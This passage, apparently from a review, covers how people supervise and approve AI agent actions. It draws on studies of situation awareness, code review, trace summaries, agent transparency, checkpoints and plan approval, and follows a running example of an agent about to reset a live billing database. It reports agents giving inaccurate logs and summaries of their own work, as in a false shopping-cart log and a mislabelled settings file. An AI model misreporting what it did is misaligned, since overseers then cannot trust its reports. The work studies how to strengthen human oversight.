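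Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and found 241 reported correlations, of which fewer than half were significant. The average correlation was 0.46 after Endsley's filtering but 0.29 with everything included. They also calculated how easily a paper could earn full marks. The typical paper tested 24 people and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of that size has a 41% chance of finding any one of them significant. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is

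1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

Even if awareness had nothing to do with performance, about 14% of such papers would earn full marks by luck.

Awareness probably helps people perform better. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association. But a correlation of 0.29 means that differences in measured awareness are associated with only about 8% of the variation in performance (0.29² ≈ 0.08). To find out whether approvers make good decisions, researchers therefore have to record the decisions as well as the answers to questions.

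### Questions for the billing session

Suppose researchers recreate the session with the database reset. At step 4, the agent copies the live settings file in half of the sessions and the right one in the other half. At step 11, the developer answers the approval prompt. Before anything runs, the screen goes blank and she gets these questions.

| Level | Question | Answer if the settings are live | Answer if the settings are for testing |
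|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where did the current settings file come from? | The agent copied it from another folder | The agent copied it from another folder |
| 1 | Which database does it name? | `billing-live` | `billing-test` |
| 2 | Whose records are in that database? | Real customers' | Invented customers' |
| 2 | Is it the database you wanted to reset? | No | Yes |
| 3 | What will happen to tonight's bills if the command runs? | They will not go out | They will go out as usual |

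The approver should also get some questions unrelated to the danger, or she will learn from the list where to look. The National Academies include an AI system's goals, the status of its tasks and its projected actions in what people need to be aware of. Questions such as "What is the agent trying to do now?" would cover these. She should not be able to change earlier answers, since a later question might make her reconsider them.

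Each answer scores 1 if it matches the true state of the files and the database, and 0 if it is wrong or "don't know". The researchers should take that state from the system itself, not from the agent's summary. They also have to allow for guessing. If a question has *k* options, nobody chooses "don't know", and a share *p* of people answer correctly, the share who actually knew is roughly

(*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

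If 40% pick the right database from four, only about 20% knew it.

The scores for each level should stay separate, because a single total could have hidden the loss of understanding in the navigation experiment.

A low score has to be compared with what the developer could have known. In the commentary that opens Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), Charles Billings uses Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly. Attainable awareness is what a perfect observer would have after taking in all the available information, and actual awareness is what the person has. Researchers could estimate attainable awareness by giving an expert the same screen and unlimited time. If the expert can't name the database either, the prompt lacked the information.

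If the expert can name the database but the developer can't, she either didn't read that information or didn't retain it, and a record of the pages she opened would help to show which. If she names the live database but expects tonight's bills to go out, she read the information but didn't understand it. If she answers every question correctly but has just approved the reset, she did so for some other reason, perhaps haste or deference to the agent. The questions can therefore distinguish the three reasons for a wrong approval, which a catch rate alone can't do.

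The researchers question the approver only after she has decided, because a question about the database could make her check it. This works properly only once, since after the first freeze she knows what to look for. But Endsley found that SAGAT detects less when researchers freeze a task only once or twice. A study of approvers would therefore need many people, or several freezes with questions varied enough that nobody could prepare for them.

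### When people rate their own awareness

Asking approvers how well they understood the situation is much easier than testing them. The most common questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which people fill in after the task. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Endsley compared such ratings with scores from two tests, SAGAT and SPAM. A few studies found moderate correlations, but most found no significant correlation.

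Endsley's explanation is that the ratings reflect people's confidence and how busy they were. In one study, participants answered questions and reported how sure they were of each answer. Their SART ratings rose with their confidence and fell with their accuracy. The outcome can also affect the ratings, since people whose task went well tend to assume that they understood it. In *Skilled and Unaware*, Hamilton, Mancuso and colleagues treat factual questions as a measure of what people know about a situation, and ratings as a measure of what they think they know.

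The warning about counting significant results applies here too. If the studies in this meta-analysis typically had about 24 participants, a true correlation of 0.29 would not have reached significance in most of them. So ratings may carry some information about awareness, but not enough to replace the questions. The practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they fully understood their agents gave this kind of rating.

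### Thirty-six programmers and six tasks

A recent experiment shows that people's confidence when checking an agent's work can differ greatly from their ability to detect its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Six participants were beginners, 23 were intermediate and 7 were advanced.

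Each person had six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In two others it had a visible failure, such as returning an empty result, which made the automatic checks fail and was pointed out in a comment. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. One silent defect made a function that calculated what gym members owed ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Another merged two classes into one if the second began exactly when the first ended.

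Participants could read the full requirements, inspect and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before moving on, but the researchers had told them these covered only basic functionality. The tasks came in two rounds of three, one of each kind, and between rounds participants saw how their first three solutions had done.

They resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a recorded outcome: 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The rate varied by task, from 1 of 12 for the merged classes to 9 of 12 for the refunds, so a different set of defects could easily have given a very different overall rate.

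Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Seeing their results between rounds barely changed this, although many had just learned they had handed in faulty code.

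Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were more useful. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect but not the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. People apparently had some sense of when they had checked more than usual. But someone who generally gave high ratings had not necessarily checked more than someone who gave low ones, so a single rating from an approver would be hard to interpret.

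Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to fixing the defect and testing the code again, so the difference does not show that slower checking catches more. The tasks that took longest also did not have the highest success rates. Participants averaged 6.1 minutes on the refunds, where they did best, and 8.7 minutes on the merged classes, where they did worst.

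Participants also spent more time without typing when they resolved a defect than when they didn't (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Smart glasses tracked their gaze and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing, but neither device's data reliably distinguished success from failure. Eye tracking might therefore show that an approver had looked at a line, but not whether she understood it.

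The share of silent defects that participants resolved rose with programming skill, from 2 of 12 among beginners to 39.1% among intermediates and 8 of 14 among advanced programmers. The beginner and advanced rates are imprecise because those groups were small, but the overall trend was statistically significant. People who often handed whole tasks to an AI agent were no better at catching its mistakes. If the same holds for approvals, knowing what commands do may help an approver more than having answered many prompts.

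### Where the checking failed

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each participant got towards finding a silent defect. This table counts the tasks that reached each stage.

| Stage | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Tested something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
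| Recognised the defect from it | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved the defect by any route | 10 | 18 |

Nearly all participants did some extra checking, but much of it could not have found the problem. Some reran the example they were given or asked the agent to "check" its own code. One participant said that when the tests and checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." To find the refund defect by testing, a participant had to think to enter a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the total was not zero.

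In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect. In five, they produced it but did not see what it meant, and in four, they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it. The five failures to interpret the evidence are the clearest cases of missing comprehension, because the decisive result was on the screen. The 34 are hard to classify as either missing or unread information, because everything needed was available but participants had to know what to test, as Olson's pilots had to know which page of the flight computer to open.

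An approver can refuse an action she recognises as wrong without having to fix it. Counting the four defects that participants recognised but did not fix as catches brings the total to 32 of 71, or 45%. The study does not report how often participants wrongly flagged correct code, so some of the improvement in the second round could reflect general suspicion. One participant said that failing a task had suggested there "might be a trap in the questions". But participants checked no more often in the second round. They chose better tests and interpreted the results better, which suggests they had learned something about where such code goes wrong.

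### After a visible failure

When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but the effect may wear off after a single success. If so, an approver who has just caught a bad command might check the next prompt carefully but be careless again by the one after.

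The 11 tasks came from only six people, so one or two weak programmers among them could account for much of the difference. The comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the researchers call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

The 9.1% is also oddly low. Participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round resolved 38.9% of silent defects. If the only effect of a visible failure were a boost that faded, the six people should have fallen back to about that level. Chance, differences between people, or tiredness (all six met the silent defect as the last task of each round) seem at least as likely as a fading boost to explain so low a figure.

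### Finished code and single steps

These participants had the requirements, all of the code and as much time as they wanted, which is far more than someone has when looking at `prisma migrate reset` on a phone. They still left most of the silent defects in place. Access to the relevant information therefore does not guarantee that people will understand it, and an approver with a complete log could fail in the same ways.

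The study's participants judged finished code and looked for errors in its logic, some of them subtle. None of them approved or refused a step, so the 39% doesn't estimate how many harmful tool calls an approver would catch. An approver judges one action before it happens and may only need to notice that it touches the wrong database. But she can't safely use these programmers' most useful method, which was to run the code and look at the result. A developer can test a billing function on an invented refund without harm, but running the reset to find out which database it empties would delete the data.

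## Restoring awareness when the prompt appears

The developer at step 11 depends on what the prompt shows her or lets her open. The software could give her the whole action history, a summary of it, a list of what has changed since she last looked, the agent's reason for the request, or a statement of what the command will affect and whether she can undo it.

### The full action history

A complete action history mainly supports level 1 awareness, because it contains the facts but the approver must still work out what they mean. The colleague on call needs it most because they saw none of the steps. But in a long session, the copied settings file is one entry among many, and nothing marks it as important.

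In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied how well people find errors in such a record. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It shows what they call the trace: the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

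In the first of their three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. The result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

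These failures were partly the agent's fault, but participants often missed them. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." That participant had the information and saw that it mattered, so a fuller history would not have helped.

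Most participants wanted to do other work while the agent ran, as the billing developer did. They liked having a trace to come back to, but nine of the 12 complained that it was long, repetitive or hard to understand. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back."

The history can also be false. In the one failed pizza attempt, the participant read and believed a log that listed three items as added to the cart, when the cart held only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the mistake. An approver is safer with a record made by the software that carries out the agent's actions, because that software can note which file the agent copied even if the agent is mistaken about it.

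### Summaries of what the agent did

A summary can support level 2 awareness by selecting the important facts and connecting them, but it can also leave out the decisive one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary in their second study. Twelve employees, eight of whom had also been in the first study, reviewed finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

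The Flowchart design showed the agent's steps as connected boxes. The Citation design gave a short written justification, with phrases that linked to the relevant screenshots. The Specification design listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests. Participants could open the full trace in all three designs.

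| Design | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each design had its own three tasks, so the errors in the Specification tasks may have been easier to find. Participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. When participants accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was that the agent's steps made sense. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart encourages this mistake because an error inside a step doesn't change the sequence. "Restore missing settings, reset test database, run tests" would look equally sensible to the billing developer.

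Checking the outcome against requirements avoids some of this, but participants found it hard to judge the outcome without knowing how the agent had reached it. They went back to the full trace eight times with the Specification design, four times with the Flowchart design and twice with the Citation design.

A summary written by the agent can also repeat the agent's mistake. If the agent mistook the live settings file for the test one and copied it, it will report that it restored the test settings. The researchers wrote these summaries by hand but deliberately followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the design showed the requirement as met. Asking a second model to write the summary would solve the problem only if that model opened the settings file instead of relying on the same account.

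### Faster checking and more confidence

For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the Specification into the trace. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, and symbols showed whether the agent had met a requirement, contradicted it or failed to find the information. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half of them with wrong answers, using the standard trace for four and the new interface for the other four.

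The results are given as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of individual results:

*g* = (new average − old average) / standard deviation × a correction for small samples

When participants recognised a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the standard trace. After correction, the speed-up was 0.65 standard deviations, a medium effect by the convention that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18, just below the level for a small effect. However, when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, and this effect was large (0.85).

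| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts overall | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in this table follow from the study's published averages, and they are less encouraging than the 0.18. Participants recognised the same number of wrong answers with and without the new interface. Their accuracy rose slightly only because they stopped rejecting right answers. If these had been approval decisions, the catch rate would have stayed at 54% and the false alarm rate would have fallen from 8% to zero.

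The rise in misplaced confidence is worrying for approvals because someone who feels sure has little reason to open the history. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks caused it, since they appeared beside every requirement the agent claimed to have met, including those it had not.

With only 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the speed-up runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no speed-up, and the interval for the effect on participants' confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference in accuracy between the interfaces.

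### Changes since the approver last looked

The developer knows what state the program was in when she turned to her email, so a list of what has changed since then could be enough. Such a list supports level 1 awareness, and there is good evidence from a different task that it helps.

In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005), 35 people watched a map of about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an aircraft turning towards their ship. The screen went blank five times in each 15-minute scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. One group had no help in catching up. The others had one of four aids:

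- a replay of the interruption at 20 times normal speed
- the same replay with red triangles on aircraft that had changed
- red triangles on the live map, without a replay
- a table giving the time, the aircraft and a short description of each change

People with the table missed no changes and reported them 57% faster than people with no aid. After an interruption, they took about 10 seconds to report each change, compared with 23 seconds for people with no aid. People with the plain replay took 32 seconds and reported only half of those changes. People with the triangles on the live map missed few changes but made the most errors, because they could see which aircraft had changed but had to guess how.

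People with the plain replay kept using it, about 30 times per scenario, although they would have been faster without it. St. John and colleagues attribute this to people overestimating their own powers of observation. Developers who ask for a recording of the agent's session may be making the same mistake.

For the billing session, a line such as "Step 4: settings file copied from another folder; database is now `billing-live`" would be equivalent to the table, while "settings changed" alone would be more like a red triangle.

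The table in the experiment could rely on the simulation to identify significant changes, but a list of an agent's changes would have no such source. Software can list every file an agent has touched, but if there are 40 of them, the settings file is again easy to miss. A filter that hid trivial changes might well hide this one, since copying a missing file looks trivial. Software can also record when the developer last answered a prompt, but not what she took in. The list would have to cover the whole session for the colleague on call, who has seen none of it.

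Experiments with automated cars have found that catching up takes time even when everything relevant is in view. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared people who drove throughout with people who took back control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a potential hazard. Those who took back control needed at least eight seconds to anticipate hazards as well as those who drove throughout. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) report that earlier research put the figure at about seven seconds for drivers who had been looking elsewhere.

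People can act before they understand the situation. According to EE World, an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over from an automated car in non-critical conditions. The quickest were probably steering before they fully understood the traffic around them. An approver can press "Yes" just as quickly without understanding the action but, unlike a driver, won't see a hazard ahead that prompts a correction.

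The figure of seven or eight seconds should not be applied to approvals, because a driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, whereas the developer has to find out about something that happened seven steps ago. The four minutes or so that Magentic-UI's users needed to recognise a wrong answer may be a better guide for someone reviewing a whole task, though a manager with two minutes between meetings doesn't have that long.

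### The agent's stated reason

Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model in 2014 of what an agent should tell the people who supervise it. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model has three levels, each meant to support the matching level of Endsley's situation awareness. In the billing session, they might look like this:

| SAT level | What the agent communicates | Example |
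|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal and what is happening | "I am resetting the test database." |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "The settings file was missing, so I restored it. The database now needs a reset." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | "The test tables will be empty. I have not checked which database the settings name." |

The agent's reason is level 2 information, and researchers can test how it affects approvals by showing it to some people and withholding it from others. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that did this, each with 60 participants. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Over three missions, it made 18 suggestions, six of them wrong. The simulation paused until the participant accepted or rejected each one, much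 as an agent waits at an approval prompt. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation.

One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason, such as a possible bomb on the road. A third group saw the suggestion, the reason, and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report. Everyone received messages from a commander with the information they needed to judge the suggestions, for instance that a danger had passed.

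In the first experiment, participants who saw no reason accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong suggestions. Those who saw the reason accepted 1.14, but those who also saw the report's age accepted 2.65. In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on the suggested route as well as the original one, and RoboLeader's explanations were longer. The corresponding figures were 1.00, 0.90 and 1.50, and these differences were not statistically significant. Converted to rates, and with the good suggestions included, the results are:

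| Shown with the suggestion | Catch rate, experiment 1 | False alarm rate, experiment 1 | Catch rate, experiment 2 | False alarm rate, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 46% | 7% | 83% | 31% |
| Reason | 81% | 9% | 85% | 32% |
| Reason and age of report | 56% | 6% | 75% | 26% |

The first experiment is the best evidence here that a stated reason can help. The catch rate nearly doubled while the false alarm rate barely changed, so people were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. This is probably because they could check the reason. For example, someone who reads that RoboLeader's suggestion is meant to avoid a bomb can compare this with the commander's message that the road is clear.

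Adding the report's age may have undone most of the gain because the age was ambiguous. A six-hour-old report might or might not be out of date, and Wright and colleagues think this uncertainty encouraged people to defer to the agent.

In the second experiment, people caught more of the wrong suggestions even when the suggestions came without a reason, but they also refused about 30% of the good ones. They made about 13 correct decisions out of 18, slightly fewer than the 14 to 16 in the first experiment. Seeing more hazards seems to have made them more willing to refuse suggestions without making them much better at choosing which to refuse. This comparison across experiments is less reliable than one between groups in the same experiment.

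In the first experiment, however, participants who saw the reason did not score significantly higher on questions about comprehension, the level of awareness that the reason is supposed to support. They also rated the system as less usable than the other two groups did, although they made the best decisions with it. Designers who ask approvers which prompt they prefer might therefore choose one that leads to worse decisions.

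An agent's reason for an action misleads when it leaves out the false premise behind that action. "You asked me to reset the test database" is true, but it gives the developer nothing to check unless she thinks to ask which database the settings point to. RoboLeader's reasons came from a script, but a language model's explanations may not match the process that produced its output, according to research cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

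Other experiments on transparency have had broadly similar results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 of them. Three found that people judged an agent's proposals more accurately when they saw more about how it had arrived at them. Nine measured situation awareness, and these found either an improvement or no effect. Only two found that the extra information increased mental workload. However, 12 of the 17 used students or other people who were not experts in the task.

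One experiment in the review is a useful guide to what a reason should contain, though the evidence is only self-ratings. Nuclear plant operators rated their awareness higher when the automation reported which equipment had failed and why, but not when it reported only what it was doing.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but some studies found no benefit or found that people became more inclined to agree with the machine.

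### Target, effects and reversibility

The target of an action is the thing it will change, such as a particular database. Naming the target supports level 1 awareness and, for the reset command, lets people distinguish two otherwise identical prompts. Tests are still needed to show how often people would notice and understand the name.

A statement of effects supports level 3 awareness because the approver doesn't have to predict what will happen. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, a robot told people what it saw and what it was doing, and they were no more aware when it also gave its purpose, such as turning to avoid a collision. In another, on helicopters working with drones, awareness improved when the display added the agent's reasoning, the projected outcomes and the uncertainties together. Hossain and colleagues' test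 of a prompt organised around consequences was too small to settle the question.

Stating a command's effects without its target can mislead. "This command deletes all data" is true of every reset, so it would make the developer warier of harmless resets as well as harmful ones. The software may also predict that Prisma will empty the tables but not detect that tonight's bills depend on them. For `npm test`, it may not be able to predict even the direct effects, because the command runs whatever code the project contains.

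An action's reversibility indicates how much harm a wrong "Yes" would do, which is also level 3 information. But "reversible" covers very different situations. Grigorev recovered his database from a backup, but only after 24 hours without it. The label might also make people careless about steps that are easy to undo but dangerous to leave in place. For example, the agent's copying of the settings file at step 4 was completely reversible until someone approved step 11.

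### The database prompt, redesigned

A prompt for the reset could combine the more promising of these elements. The number of records below is invented.

| Line | What the developer sees | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | `prisma migrate reset` | The tool call | Already shown |
| Target | `billing-live` | The settings the command will use | Argument from identical prompts |
| Your request | "Reset the test database" | Her own message | Indirect, from Hossain and colleagues |
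| Effect | Deletes 48,210 customer records and leaves the tables empty | Prisma's known behaviour and a count of the records | Mixed |
| Undo | Only from last night's backup, losing today's changes | The backup system | Conjecture |
| Changed since your last answer | Step 4: settings file copied from another folder; database is now `billing-live` | A record kept by the software | Experiment on monitoring aircraft |
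| Agent's reason, not checked | "The settings are restored, so I can reset the test database." | The agent | RoboLeader and other transparency experiments |

The target and the request are on neighbouring lines so that the developer can see "live" next to "test". This should also help the colleague on call, who otherwise doesn't know what the developer asked for. Hossain and colleagues support this design only indirectly, because their volunteers saw the user's instructions together with a log. It is a conjecture that people will notice the contradiction when the lines are close together.

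The prompt includes the number of customer records to help readers who don't recognize `billing-live` as the name of a live database. A number that large suggests real data because test databases rarely hold so many records, though some companies test on copies of real data. The backup line states what restoring the backup would do, as well as the backup's age, because RoboLeader's users did worse when they saw an age and had to decide for themselves what it meant.

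Only the command and the reason for it come from the agent. The reason appears last and is labelled as unchecked, and the prompt has no green ticks. These choices respond to the false cart log and the misplaced confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found, but those studies don't establish that the label or the position would reduce deference.

The line about the settings file would link to step 4 of the action history. Magentic-UI's users liked such links. The links may have helped them find errors faster, but did not help them find more errors. The prompt should also let the developer ask a question before she decides. In the first Magentic-UI study, four participants wanted a way to respond to such requests other than accepting or rejecting them.

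The software would need to check the target again when the command runs, because another agent or a colleague could change the settings while the prompt is open. A "Yes" to resetting `billing-test` should not allow a reset of `billing-live`.

Seven lines may be too many for someone who answers dozens of prompts a day, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most silent defects even with far more information available. If there is room for only one extra line, that line should state the target. Researchers could test whether the other lines are worth including by showing the short and long versions to different groups and checking whether people still read the long one at the sixtieth prompt.

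## Changing what people approve and when they are asked

Even the redesigned prompt would reach the developer seven steps after the agent copied the settings file. She could instead review the work at intervals, approve a plan before the agent starts, stay involved between prompts, or leave most decisions to an automatic checker and decide only the cases it passes to her.

### Checking at intervals

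At a checkpoint, the agent stops so that a person can review everything it has done since the last one. Frequent checkpoints take up the person's time, but if they are rare, one early mistake can spoil all the work that follows.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, turned this trade-off into a model. They first watched eight people use agents and noticed a common pattern. A person confirms whether the result looks right and, if it doesn't, goes back through the steps to diagnose the first error. The person then corrects it and waits while the agent redoes the work from there. For each possible position of the next checkpoint, the model adds up the time this is likely to take:

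expected time = confirmation + P(no error) × time for the rest + Σ P(first error at step *m*) × (diagnosis + correction + redoing + time for the rest from step *m*)

Suppose an agent takes 10 steps and gets each one right with probability 0.9. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step during diagnosis takes 5, and redoing a step takes 20. If the user checks after every step, each step costs an average of

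(10 + 0.1 × (5 + 20)) / 0.9 ≈ 13.9 seconds

or 139 seconds for the task. Dividing by 0.9 allows for the chance that the redone step goes wrong too. The same method gives the times for other schedules, and for a better agent that gets 99% of its steps right. They leave out the agent's first attempt and the time spent explaining corrections, which are the same for every schedule.

| When the user checks | 90% of steps right | 99% of steps right |
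|---|---|---|
| After every step | 139 seconds | 104 seconds |
| After every second step | 103 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Halfway and at the end | 112 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Only at the end | 166 seconds | 25 seconds |

Checking only at the end is slowest with the weaker agent, because redoing work takes up 122 of the 166 seconds, but fastest with the better agent. So in the model, as agents improve, it becomes faster to ask people less often, which leaves them more to catch up on each time.

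Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The model's checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), compared with checking only at the end. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation took 38% less time because people had only the latest steps to consider. This suggests that short stretches of work are easier to follow, although the study measured time and not what people knew.

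Two of the model's assumptions matter for harmful actions. The first is that a person at a checkpoint always recognises an error, but in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight people, the participant failed to identify one. The second is that redoing the work repairs the damage. If one of the ten steps has a 1% chance of causing a 24-hour outage like Grigorev's, the expected loss is 864 seconds, far more than the 79-second difference between the best and worst schedules for the better agent. A checkpoint is therefore worth having before an irreversible action, even when the agent is very reliable, if the person there can recognise the danger. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions as future work.

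### Approving a plan

A person who approves a plan can object before the agent has done anything. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests, which might mean that they judge plans better. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested people's judgement of plans directly by having 248 people use an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, for six simulated tasks such as repaying a credit card and booking flights. Some could edit the assistant's plan, while others had to accept it. In each group, some people approved or changed each action, and others let the assistant carry out the plan alone.

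The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted trust as well placed if someone trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups scored 50% or 51%. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would also have scored 50%. The people who could not edit the plans could see them in full, but they distrusted about 13% of the flawed ones and about 13% of the correct ones. If they had been approvers, their catch rate would have been about the same as their false alarm rate.

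People's edits improved some plans but made others worse. In a currency task, the original plan put two transactions into one step, so the assistant always missed one of them. Editing the plan raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But edits lowered the average quality of all three plans that had been correct.

A correct plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. For a trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases when it worked alone and in 22% to 23% when people reviewed each action. The developer would also be right to approve the billing agent's plan, because the danger arises only when the agent picks the wrong settings file. Approving a plan can prevent some harms that depend on the goal, but the reviewer cannot yet see the state the task will be in when the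 agent acts.

Current agents write much better plans than GPT-3.5 did. Their plans probably contain fewer flaws, but the remaining flaws may be harder to spot.

### Watching the agent work

Someone who watches an agent throughout has a chance to notice a wrong step as it happens. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 people on websites with dark patterns (designs that trick visitors, for instance by ticking a data-sharing box in advance). Each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, doing eight more. They could let the video continue to show approval or skip the task to show disagreement.

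Across the 16 tasks, people avoided the trick an average of 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they watched the agent. Tang and colleagues write that watching helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows an improvement in 10, no change in four and a decline in two.

The study compared people working alone with people watching an agent, so it doesn't show how much watching added to the agent's own judgement. In earlier tests without a supervisor, Operator had avoided the trick in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. People who watched it avoided the trick about 98% of the time in those 11 tasks, but only 54% in the five where it had asked. If the recordings followed the same pattern as the tests, people made most of their mistakes where the agent left the decision to them. People working alone did even worse on those five tasks (33%), so the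 tricks were hard to spot, and watching the agent up to that point did not make the decision easy.

Some of the improvement came from participants abandoning tasks. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This avoided the trick but left the task unfinished. Tang and colleagues had no versions of the websites without tricks, so they could not measure how often people would abandon a harmless task.

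Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they watched and 59% of the tasks they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 people had to guess why the agent chose what it did. This resembles the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris described.

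Each session lasted only about an hour, and someone who has to watch all day gets little benefit from having an agent.

### Doing some of the work by hand

Designers of cockpits and control rooms have tried occasionally giving part of the work back to people, an approach called adaptive automation. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people fly a simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People noticed few of the system's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task by hand for 10 minutes. After the automation resumed, they noticed more failures than people who had not done the task by hand.

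The benefit was in monitoring and may not extend to understanding what an agent has done. Whether it does probably depends on which part of the work the person does. A developer who restores the missing settings file herself has to choose the file, so she is more likely to notice which database it specifies. If she repairs a failing test by hand and leaves the settings to the agent, she learns nothing about the database. Neither task helps the colleague on call, who is not there while she works.

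Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to keep supervisors alert and skilled, drawing on research into other kinds of automation. For agents, these are still only proposals. Some deliberately add a step to approval. An approver might have to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" In the billing session, that question could lead the developer to check which database the settings point to, because her approval assumes it is the test copy. But by her fiftieth prompt, she might type "none" without thinking.

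They also suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. A batch covering steps 4 to 10 would include the copied file. But the batch must end before step 11, or the review will come after the reset.

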